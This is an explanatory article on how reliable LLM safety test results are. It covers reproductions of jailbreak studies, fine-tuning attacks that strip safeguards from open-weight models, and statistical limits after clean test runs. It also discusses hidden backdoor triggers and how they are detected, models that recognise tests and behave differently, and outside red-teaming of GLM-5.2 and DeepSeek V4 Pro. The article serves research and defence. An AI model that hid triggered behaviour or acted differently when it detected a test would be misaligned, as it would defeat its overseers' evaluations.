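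A judge needs to be checked more than once. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges become less reliable when they score answers from a model or an attack they weren't validated on. A judge that works well on the developer's original model may therefore do worse on a heavily compressed build that writes less fluently.

### Thirty rebuilt tests

When other teams rebuild a test from its published description, all these differences can combine. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published jailbreak methods in *Jailbreak Foundry*. AI agents read each paper, planned the program, wrote it and checked it against the plan. The researchers then chose one result from each paper and ran the rebuilt method with the same model and prompts and, where possible, the same judge. They compared the resulting attack success rate with the published one.

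The rebuilt rates were on average only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, because large gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it. The mean absolute gap, which ignores direction, was 5.7 points. Three of the listed gaps do not match the rates beside them, and correcting them raises the mean to 5.9. Eighteen of the 30 results were within five points of the published rate, six were five to ten points away, and six were more than ten.

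The average gap is also tiny partly because of the study's design. When a rebuilt method fell more than ten points short of the published rate, another agent looked for the cause and tried to fix the program. It did this for six methods and reduced their average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Methods that exceeded the published rate by more than ten points did not get the same check. Without the fixes, the overall average gap would have been one to two points below zero. Fixing only the shortfalls makes sense for building strong attacks, but it makes the average a poor measure of how well published results reproduce.

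Official code was available for 22 of the 30 methods. Those 22 averaged 2.0 points above the published rates, while the eight that the agents rebuilt from the paper alone averaged 4.5 points below. Ignoring direction, the average gap was about six points with code and five without, so code seems to have made the rebuilt attacks stronger but no closer to the published results.

A direct comparison of five methods found a similar effect. The average success rate was 66.5% when the agents had only the paper and 86.3% when they also had the code. The papers had reported 77.0%. Fang and colleagues chose some of the five because their rebuilt versions had exceeded the reported rates by the most, so the size of the effect may not be typical. They attribute the largest differences partly to more reliable retries, which made the rebuilt tests slightly different from the originals.

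These gaps are probably wider than those a careful outsider would find when rerunning a test on a downloaded build. All 30 comparisons used closed models, which their owners may have changed since the original tests, and in three cases GPT-4o replaced human judges. On the other hand, half of the published rates were 90% or higher, so reruns could not exceed them by much. The study concerns attacks, whose inventors benefit from high rates, so it provides no direct evidence about the low rates that repackagers like to publish.

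### Reproductions that overturned a claim

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), one of two earlier reproductions, examined a claim that translating requests into a less common language worked against GPT-4 43% of the time. The original paper included the beginning of an answer that appeared to explain how to make a bomb. Souly and colleagues tried the attack and found that most of the full answers were vague or incoherent and contained nothing an attacker could use. The original study had counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success.

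Souly and colleagues then tested how common this kind of error was. Five people rated 1,361 answers, produced by 17 jailbreak methods and four models, from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully harmful. A program that searched for refusal phrases scored the answers on average 0.48 higher than the people did. It also tended to rank the less useful jailbreaks above the more useful ones. Four earlier judges based on language models scored 0.15 to 0.35 too high. Souly and colleagues built their own judge, which also scores how specific and convincing an answer is, and its average error was about 0.01.

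Later work suggests that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the answers it scores. In the test by Wan and colleagues, a phrase-searching program wrongly counted only 27 of 1,040 answers as harmful, probably because most of the 1,040 were ordinary refusals. The HarmBench classifier had almost no average error in the 2024 comparison, but it missed 21 of the 48 harmful answers in the 2026 one.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran tests of RepNoise and TAR, two safeguards meant to keep an open-weight model safe even after someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. They used the original developers' code and models and repeated each fine-tuning run five times. For RepNoise, the only change was to shuffle the training data differently in each run.

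The published numbers fell within the range of the new results, and with shuffling switched off, the RepNoise code reproduced the published results. But in the worst of the five runs, the safeguard often failed. At two of the three training speeds tested, the RepNoise model became almost as harmful as the unprotected one. TAR's developers had reported that their model scored between about 25% and 45% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, where guessing gives 25%. In the new runs, its highest score in each of the three setups was above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR was applied.

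Small changes to the method also affected the results. Both safeguards failed more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training program with a widely used one. The first version of TAR scored near 25% under the standard procedure but over 45% when they added the model's normal chat template and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but responded poorly to harmless biology questions.

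The original results were therefore reproducible, but they did not support the claim that the safeguards were durable. An attacker can train a model five times and keep the most harmful version, so the worst run matters more than the average.

Other teams have since reached similar conclusions about additional safeguards. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added safeguards, against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering method. For every model, at least one attempt raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 while reducing general ability by no more than 10%. The paper also cites a comparison by Casper and colleagues, in which developers of safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best result in other teams' tests is several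 hundred.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) kept the fine-tuning method the same but trained for longer. They applied six safeguards to four models and trained each combination at three speeds. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at release, though one safeguard kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in some runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability.

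### How large a gap should cast doubt

The result of rerunning a safety test depends on what the second tester kept the same. The ranges below, drawn from the studies above, are rough guides for a test of about 500 prompts.

| Second test | Gap that does not by itself cast doubt on the published number |
|---|---|
| Same build, prompts, settings and judge, with one answer per prompt | Up to about three points, and less if the model refuses nearly everything |
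| Same answers, different judge | Several points. At low rates, one result can be four times the other |
| Test rebuilt from a published description | Up to about ten points |
| Different number of attempts per prompt | Any size, because the rates measure different things |

The three-point figure comes from applying the coin-toss calculation for Llama to 520 prompts. The ten-point figure comes from the 30 rebuilt tests, 24 of which were within ten points of the published rate. The other six show that a larger gap can have an innocent explanation, but someone should look for the cause before relying on either number.

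The gap in percentage points is a poor guide when the reported rate of harmful answers is at or near zero. If the invented card reports 0 harmful answers out of 520 and a matched rerun finds 10, the gap is only 1.9 points, well inside the table's first range. But the paired test from the rerun procedure gives a p-value of about 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

When a gap is too large, the testers can go through the rerun procedure's checks on judging and settings, then run both setups again with several seeds. If the gap remains, that is good evidence that the published number is wrong for that build. It doesn't show that the repackager was dishonest, since they may have tested a different file by mistake.

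A claim about the worst case can be wrong even when repeated tests give results close to the published ones. The published results for RepNoise and TAR fell within the range that Qi and colleagues found, but one successful attack in five attempts was enough to refute the claim that the safeguards would hold.

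## What a sample of prompts can and cannot establish

Nobody can test a language model on everything a user might type. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{100}=10^{500}$ possible inputs of just 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the prompts in any test. Each prompt also has so many possible answers that a tester usually can't calculate the exact probability of a harmful answer, as Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. Every safety test is therefore a sample, and what it shows about untested prompts depends on how many prompts the tester used and how the tester chose them.

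### The upper limit after a clean result

Suppose a build answers a share $p$ of some large population of prompts harmfully, and a tester draws $n$ prompts from that population at random. Each answer is harmless with probability $1-p$, so the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

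For the invented card's 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%, or about one harmful answer in 174. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to $3/n$, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and warns that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. The 0.57% is likewise an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the build's true rate could be zero.

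*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30, so skyuu72's test of the security assistant, with 46 prompts, is just large enough. The test found no harmful answers, which gives an exact limit of 6.3%, or one in 16. skyuu72's card is much better documented than the invented one, but its count supports a much weaker claim about the rate of harmful answers.

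The limit also depends on the confidence level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the exact formula over the rule of three because it works at any confidence level. At 99% confidence, the limit for 520 prompts is 0.88%. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version, which gives 0.71% at 95% confidence. A card should therefore state which version it uses.

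If a build gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts, a test of 520 prompts will still find none 59.4% of the time. At the same rate, 1,000 independent tries produce at least one harmful answer with probability $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. Many models receive far more requests than that. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) contrasts test sets of hundreds to thousands of prompts with the billions of queries that deployed models process each day.

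All these figures count answers that the judge flags. If the repackager's judge missed the same share of harmful answers as the HarmBench classifier did in the test by Wan and colleagues, a limit of 0.57% on flagged answers would mean a limit of about 1.0% on harmful ones.

### How far a clean result should change a reader's mind

Kaur, whose review of developers' documents found few exact counts, also worked out how strongly a clean result favours one view of a model over another. The calculation compares an elevated harm rate $p_u$ with an acceptable rate $p_s$. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the elevated rate divided by the chance under the acceptable one:

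$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}.$$

A ratio of 1 would mean the result is no evidence either way. With 520 prompts, an elevated rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. A reader who had thought the two rates equally likely would still give the elevated rate a 44% chance. The ratio would be 0.59 even if the comparison were with a build that never gives a harmful answer, so the small difference between the two rates is not the main reason the evidence is weak.

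Kaur rearranged the formula to find how many clean prompts a tester needs. In the table, the acceptable rate is always half the elevated rate.

| What a clean result should achieve | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Occur less than 5% of the time at the elevated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
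| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough to cut the odds that a model is unsafe tenfold if unsafe models fail on 1% of prompts, but not enough to halve those odds if they fail on 0.1%. Kaur therefore argues that such tests are informative about common harms and nearly uninformative about rare ones. How much evidence to demand depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a hundredfold cut, shown in the last row of the table.

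Kaur states the result as two theorems. Some affordable number of prompts is enough for any harm rate above a certain boundary, and no affordable test with a clean result is enough for a rate below it. If the largest affordable test has 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds at rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. That limit of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and automation may have made it too low. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. But queries that a model writes from one instruction probably resemble each other, so they would count as far fewer than 100,000 independent prompts.

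One harmful answer can be stronger evidence than a clean result. In the case above, a single harmful answer among the 520 multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 1.54, while a clean result multiplies them by 0.77, which is a smaller change. The harmful answer is stronger evidence when the elevated rate is below about 0.13%, and the clean result is stronger when it is above that.

That last finding is less surprising than it sounds. At an elevated rate of 1%, a tester would expect about five harmful answers from the worse build and two or three from the better one, so a single harmful answer is evidence for the better build, as is a clean result. Only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27% do the two results support opposite conclusions, with the clean result being stronger evidence. For the gravest harms, readers may also care less about the rate than about whether the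 build can produce a dangerous answer at all. One reproduced answer is enough to show that it can, but refusals can't rule it out, however many there are.

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs. APIsec sells security testing, so it could benefit from the idea that well-aimed attacks are worth more than large sets of stock prompts. The formulas are easy to check, and Kaur claims no mathematical novelty. The harm rates are less certain because Kaur took them from sparse published estimates and applied the same ones to eight test suites. Nobody knows which column of the table describes the invented build.

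### When prompts overlap

The calculations so far treat the 520 prompts as independent, although many AdvBench prompts are close variations of each other. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If prompts come in groups of average size $m$, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then

$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{\mathrm{DEFF}}.$$

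With groups of ten and $\rho=0.1$, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. With groups of 25, they are equivalent to about 153. The rule of three gives upper limits of roughly 1.1% and 2.0%, respectively. Kaur cautions that using the effective number in such formulas is only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

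Clustering adds more uncertainty to a clean result than to an ordinary percentage. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the width of an ordinary confidence interval grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.9 widens it by about 38%. The limit after a clean result grows roughly in proportion to the design effect itself, so the same design effect raises it by about 90%.

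The loss can be large in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, had 2,400 answers, 20 to each prompt. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth only 407 independent ones. That study did not concern safety, and repeated answers to one prompt are probably more alike than answers to different AdvBench requests.

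*SafeStart* (2026) provides at least a rough count of near-duplicates in AdvBench. It kept 383 AdvBench requests after dropping any whose wording closely matched another request in AdvBench or in the paper's other test sets. A clean result on 383 independent prompts would give a limit of 0.78%. The filter compared strings of characters, so it would have missed many paraphrases.

A repackager whose test found no failures can't estimate the correlation $\rho$ from that result, because every answer has the same score. The clustered standard error in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a common way to correct for overlapping questions, is then exactly zero. A tester would have to estimate $\rho$ from a run with some failures, such as the same prompts on a less safe build.

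### Prompts unlike real requests

The 0.57% limit applies only to the population from which the prompts are a random sample, and AdvBench is not a random sample of what users type. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average similarity in wording was 0.18 among the test prompts but 0.057 between test prompts and real queries. A measure based on meaning gave nearly the same figures.

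This comparison covers ordinary use, which red-team prompts are not meant to resemble. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so it is unknown how closely AdvBench resembles them. Without evidence linking the test prompts to real requests, a clean result sets no upper bound on harm in use. A build could refuse all 520 prompts and still comply with nearly every request phrased in the past tense or written in another language. Published attacks have used both changes.

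Rewording a request can change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer, even when the rewording isn't meant to get around refusals. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get around refusals. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% under the worst of the 25 rewordings.

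One answer per prompt also does not fully test the prompts in the set. Angell and colleagues sent each of 313 plain harmful requests to five models, once at temperature 0 and then 10,000 times at temperature 1. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B.

Judge errors could inflate these figures. A judge that flags one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model always refused. But the low figure for Olmo implies the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. Unless the judge made errors much more often on Llama's answers, most of Llama's increase is real.

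### Whether skill can replace numbers

Defenders of small tests could argue that skilled red-teamers don't need thousands of prompts, because they study each answer and adapt. Kaur's formula supports this up to a point. Suppose a skilled tester would find harmful behaviour in 90% of unsafe builds and 10% of acceptable ones. If the tester finds none, the likelihood ratio is $(1-0.9)/(1-0.1)$, or 0.11. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a tester with a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to reach the same ratio.

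If a tester chooses each message based on the previous answer, the messages are not independent, so a campaign of 100 messages counts as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different tester or random seed and using nothing from the first.

A campaign must also distinguish unsafe builds from acceptable ones. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe builds and 85% of acceptable ones, finding nothing is 0.67 times as likely for an unsafe build as for an acceptable one, which is weak evidence that a build is acceptable. Five such campaigns that find nothing provide slightly weaker evidence than one of the more discriminating kind. This is a practical problem for open-weight models. Every model in *TamperBench* was vulnerable to some form of tampering, so a campaign that allowed such tampering would have succeeded against all of them.

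Kaur's success rates are illustrative. Real ones are hard to obtain because a tester has to try the campaign on builds already known to be unsafe. The models with weakened refusals on Hugging Face could be used for this, but a tester who easily spots a model with no refusals may still miss one that fails on a single narrow subject.

Access to the weights also lets testers learn more from each answer. Angell and colleagues draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than they would have by repeatedly sampling the original model, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

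Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce harm, even if it hasn't yet done so, and extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Skill and better statistics can therefore reduce the number of prompts a tester needs. But the forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same population as the test prompts, so testers still need prompts like those the model will receive in use.

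### Hidden triggers

Sampling is almost useless for finding a fault that someone has hidden on purpose. A publisher can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase or other cue appears. If the cue is an exact sequence of three tokens, there are $10^{15}$ candidates, and a tester trying a million per second would need about 32 years to try them all. The upper limit from a clean result applies to prompts that almost never contain the cue, so it offers no protection against the person who planted the cue and can use it every time.

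Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, found that standard benchmarks, including safety benchmarks, did not separate their deliberately compromised models from clean ones.

People who have the weights can look for triggers in other ways. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits two common weaknesses of backdoored models. They tend to reproduce parts of the data used to plant the trigger, and they often respond to an incomplete trigger. In some models a single token of the trigger was enough, which would cut the search from $10^{15}$ candidates to 100,000. Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and warns that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

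The method in Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, does not require knowing the trigger or what it does. It trains a trusted model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. Prompts related to the triggers ranked far higher than expected by chance. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, and the method depends on having some such prompts in the sample.

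*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that recovers the trigger from the weights, without prompts. It identified the exact trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, but produced the wrong word for two models when the researchers disguised the changes to the weights. A clean scan is therefore useful evidence, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly concludes that open weights make investigation possible without proving that a model is harmless.

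### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently because something in the prompt looks like a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 37 open-weight models could tell test conversations from real ones better than chance. The best scored 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of this ability was sensitivity to formatting. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.644 to 0.491 once the researchers separated a prompt's format from its purpose.

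The researchers also sent 200 HarmBench requests to 35 models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Recognising a test can't explain both drops. The models may be more cautious whenever a prompt stresses that the answer matters.

Other evidence is also mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open-weight models distinguish tests from real use somewhere in their internal activity. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) adds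 that test results can err in either direction, since a model may behave worse if it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

This is a minor concern for the invented card. A user who types an AdvBench request word for word, with the same settings, gives the model the same input as the tester did, so the model cannot distinguish the two. The problem arises when someone assumes that the model will behave equally well on requests that look less like a test. It is more serious for long simulated scenarios, which can contain many signs that they are artificial.

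### Untested builds, languages and settings

Testers also sample builds, languages and settings, often without describing it as sampling. They test some and assume that the rest are similar. The 0.57% limit covers only variation between prompts, with everything else held fixed, so it does not apply to a build or language that the tester never tried.

Settings alone can change the result. Nazeri and colleagues repeatedly sent one prompt to the same model and saw no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 but four at 1.0. *SafeStart* concerns a way of serving some large models with less computation by using fewer of their specialised parts for each token, and describes the resulting loss of safety as overlooked. A host could use this setting without changing the file that the repackager tested.

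A repackager can at least choose builds at random. Suppose a repackager publishes 40 builds, four of which have lost their refusals, and tests five at random. The chance of missing all four bad builds is 57%, even if the test always recognises a bad build. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the four, the repackager would have to test 21 builds. A publisher with thousands of builds can test a much smaller share of them. If 59 randomly chosen builds all pass, the publisher can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the collection is bad. That could still be many builds, and the result doesn't show a user whether a particular untested build is one of them.

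A repackager with only a few builds would do better to start with those most likely to fail. Kadadekar's results suggest testing the most heavily compressed GGUF build, and testing any AWQ or GPTQ build separately. A good result for the 2-bit GGUF file would give some reassurance about the 4-bit file, but not the other way around. Even that reassurance is limited, because refusals don't always fall steadily as compression increases.

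There is no similar shortcut for languages. Kadadekar used English prompts, so even the good record of the Q4_K_M format covers only English. If the repackager expects people to use the invented build in Spanish and Hindi, it needs to test prompts in both languages.

### What the card may claim

If the repackager can fill in the missing details, the invented card could truthfully make this statement:

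> We sent each of the 520 English AdvBench prompts to this 4-bit file once. The file hash, settings and judge are listed below. The judge flagged no answers as harmful. If these prompts were independent random draws from a larger set of similar direct requests, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.57% of answers to that set would be flagged. Many of the prompts overlap, so the true limit is higher. We did not test jailbreaks, long conversations, other languages, hidden triggers or our other builds.

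The first two sentences describe what happened on 520 prompts, while the third concerns a wider set. NIST's *New Report* on AI evaluation (2026) draws the same distinction between performance on the questions in a benchmark and performance across "the broader universe of questions similar to those in the benchmark". The two can differ, and uncertainty is calculated differently for each.

Suppose an outsider reruns the test perfectly and also finds no harmful answers. Readers then have good reason to believe the first two sentences, but the outsider has not tried any new prompts from the wider set. The two runs together contain 1,040 answers, two for each prompt. If the two answers always agree, $\rho$ is 1 and the design effect is 2, so the effective number of prompts is still 520. The limit stays at 0.57% instead of falling to 0.29%. At temperatures above 0, a rerun can reveal an occasional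 harmful answer to one of the old prompts, but it can't show how the build handles new ones.

To lower the limit to 0.1%, the repackager or the outsider would need to run about 2,475 more prompts, independent of each other and of the first 520, and get no harmful answers.

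## Outside tests of released models compared

Repackagers usually start from a well-known model, and outsiders have tested many of those. The testers' published numbers rarely match, mostly because they sent different requests and counted different things as failures. But two findings from 2026 have support from more than one team. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, helps with hacking tasks when the request doesn't state a malicious purpose. DeepSeek V4 Pro refuses most harmful requests made directly, but often complies when testers try to get around its refusals.

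### Tests that the developer arranged

Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. According to Thinking Machines, they found nothing that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models already allow. Where safeguards were relevant, they did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of existing models. These findings address the company's question of whether releasing the weights would make matters worse, but they don't show users how often Inkling complies with harmful requests. The comparison is also imprecise because existing open-weight models vary widely. In a December 2026 test of 15 such models, described below, the rate of compliance with dangerous requests ranged from 3.6% to 44.2%.

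Thinking Machines summarises the results of all four outside tests in one sentence, without giving counts or scores or naming the judges. A reader would need the testers' own reports to check it.

OpenAI published much more about its tests of gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, then trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge. One of the retrained copies outscored human experts on the same test.

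On biology, the altered copy still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model on all but one of the company's own tests, and did only slightly better overall than existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues did not give the competing open models the same training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. The comparison therefore overstates how much more dangerous gpt-oss is, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that releasing it added little risk.

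SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further biology tests with OpenAI. The altered copy scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above a DeepSeek model with web access. OpenAI's paper includes these scores. According to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that even the altered copy fell short of the "High" capability level in biology and hacking.

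An outsider can't reproduce this work because OpenAI kept the altered weights private and the training relied on internal software and data. The researchers also started from a near-final version of the model and caution that their numbers are not exactly comparable with those for the released version. A well-funded team could still attempt a replication, because anyone can download gpt-oss-120b and train their own version.

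### GLM-5.2: most requests refused, or none

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without reporting any safeguard results, so outside tests are the main source of information on its refusals. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* in 2026. The nonprofit SaferAI also tested the model, and The Next Web reported its results in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

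CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, while SaferAI found that the model refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks. The two findings are compatible, because CAISI also saw no refusals on ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 seems to react to stated bad intentions more than to the task itself.

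Not every model would do SaferAI's tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI's result also adds to CAISI's, because ten tasks are a small sample. A model that refuses up to 26% of such tasks could still refuse none of ten, by the same calculation that gives the upper limit for a clean result.

The biology results are harder to reconcile. In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models but less often than the other Chinese models, so it must have refused some. SaferAI recorded no refusals. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI asked questions whose answers have legitimate as well as dangerous uses, which gives a model less reason to refuse. OpenAI saw a similar pattern with gpt-oss, which refused a substantial share of the questions on only one of four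 biology tests. Confirming this would require both sets of questions, and CAISI keeps its set private.

CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained. It tried 30 public jailbreaks and chose the most effective one for each model. Even that jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers to hacking requests less detailed. A tester who recorded only whether the model complied would have missed this, as happened with the empty jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues examined.

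Testers agree more readily about what GLM-5.2 can do. CAISI put its hacking ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached the same conclusion using its own set of narrow tasks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model did best on short, well-defined tasks. Agreement is easier here because an attack on software either works or doesn't, whereas judges can differ over whether an answer is harmful.

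For its next model, Z.ai instead released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: from 0% to 100%

Two outside teams tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported FAR.AI's results in May, and the testing firm Superagent's study for Ubicloud followed in July. The second study's writers believed it was the first public safety study of the models it covered, although FAR.AI had already published on DeepSeek V4 Pro. They therefore did not try to explain why the two studies' results differed.

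The table puts the two teams' results on the same scale. Superagent published some of its results only as averages of two benchmarks, so the StrongREJECT and GCG figures are back-calculated from those averages.

| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tester | Counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism | FAR.AI | 0% |
| StrongREJECT, 60 direct requests | Superagent | 1.7% |
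| HarmBench, 400 direct requests | Superagent | 29.5% |
| 100 stored jailbreaks of the GCG type | Superagent | 2% |
| 100 stored jailbreaks of the PAIR type | Superagent | 11% |
| 12 jailbreak ideas from an adaptive attacker | Superagent | 75% |
| Three attacks chosen by the testers | FAR.AI | 98–100% |

Superagent's own results on direct requests range from 1.7% to 29.5%, so the choice of requests matters at least as much as the choice of tester. HarmBench covers a wider range of subjects than FAR.AI's test, including requests for copyrighted text. The models in Larsen's repeated tests gave especially unstable answers to such requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro could have failed mostly on those and still refused every request about weapons, but this is unconfirmed because Superagent doesn't break down the HarmBench score by subject. The other three models in its study refused 96% to 99% of the HarmBench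 requests.

The jailbreak results differ because Superagent used stored jailbreaks from a public collection, while FAR.AI targeted this particular model. Superagent notes that developers train heavily against tests like its own. FAR.AI tried three attacks, which took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of an attacker's time. One was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it still worked unchanged. The model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while under attack, so its answers were also useful to an attacker.

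Superagent's second test supports FAR.AI's conclusion. An attacking model, GLM-5.2, generated attack ideas, tried them and changed its approach when they failed. Across five kinds of failure, Superagent confirmed 40 of 63 ideas against DeepSeek V4 Pro and 6 of 60 against Claude Opus 4.8. A finding counted only if it happened again on a rerun and held up in a review meant to find reasons to dismiss it. These checks help rule out flukes, but they are not independent reproduction because the same team ran them.

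The 75% is a rough figure. With only 12 ideas, a single finding changes the rate by about eight points, and Ubicloud warns in its post that another run would produce different ideas and counts. Superagent's scoring also appears to have been stricter than FAR.AI's. It counted harmful content in the reasoning that many current models write before answering as a failure, even if the final answer was a refusal. Scoring only the final answers would have given a lower rate.

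FAR.AI's report does not give the number of prompts, the judge used to score the responses, or the code. Two of the attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time, which would fit one failure in 250 attempts or two in 500. The finding that the safeguards fail is still convincing, because the success rates are so high and a second team broke the model by other means. But an outsider who measured a success rate of 90% could not tell whether the difference from FAR.AI's result was real.

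### The service and the weights

Both teams sent their requests to DeepSeek's own service, which may run filters around the model. Someone who downloads V4 Pro gets the weights without any such filters. Ubicloud's post cites Anthropic's tests of its own filters, in which the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic tested a closed model, but a host could put similar filters around an open-weight one.

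The attack results on DeepSeek therefore carry over to the downloaded model better than the refusals do. A filter can block a harmful answer but doesn't cause one, so an attack that works on the service would probably also work on the weights alone, unless the service used a more heavily compressed build or a system prompt that weakened refusals. FAR.AI's perfect score on direct requests could be partly due to a filter, so it needs to be retested on the weights.

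CAISI avoided this problem by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own servers. It warns that tests through Z.ai's service could give different results, especially on safeguards. It used an 8-bit version because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its customers. To check its setup, CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test.

That is good practice, but few testers report doing it. It can catch a broken chat template or a bad setting, but the quantization studies showed that it does not catch a loss of refusals. The risk of such a loss is small at 8 bits.

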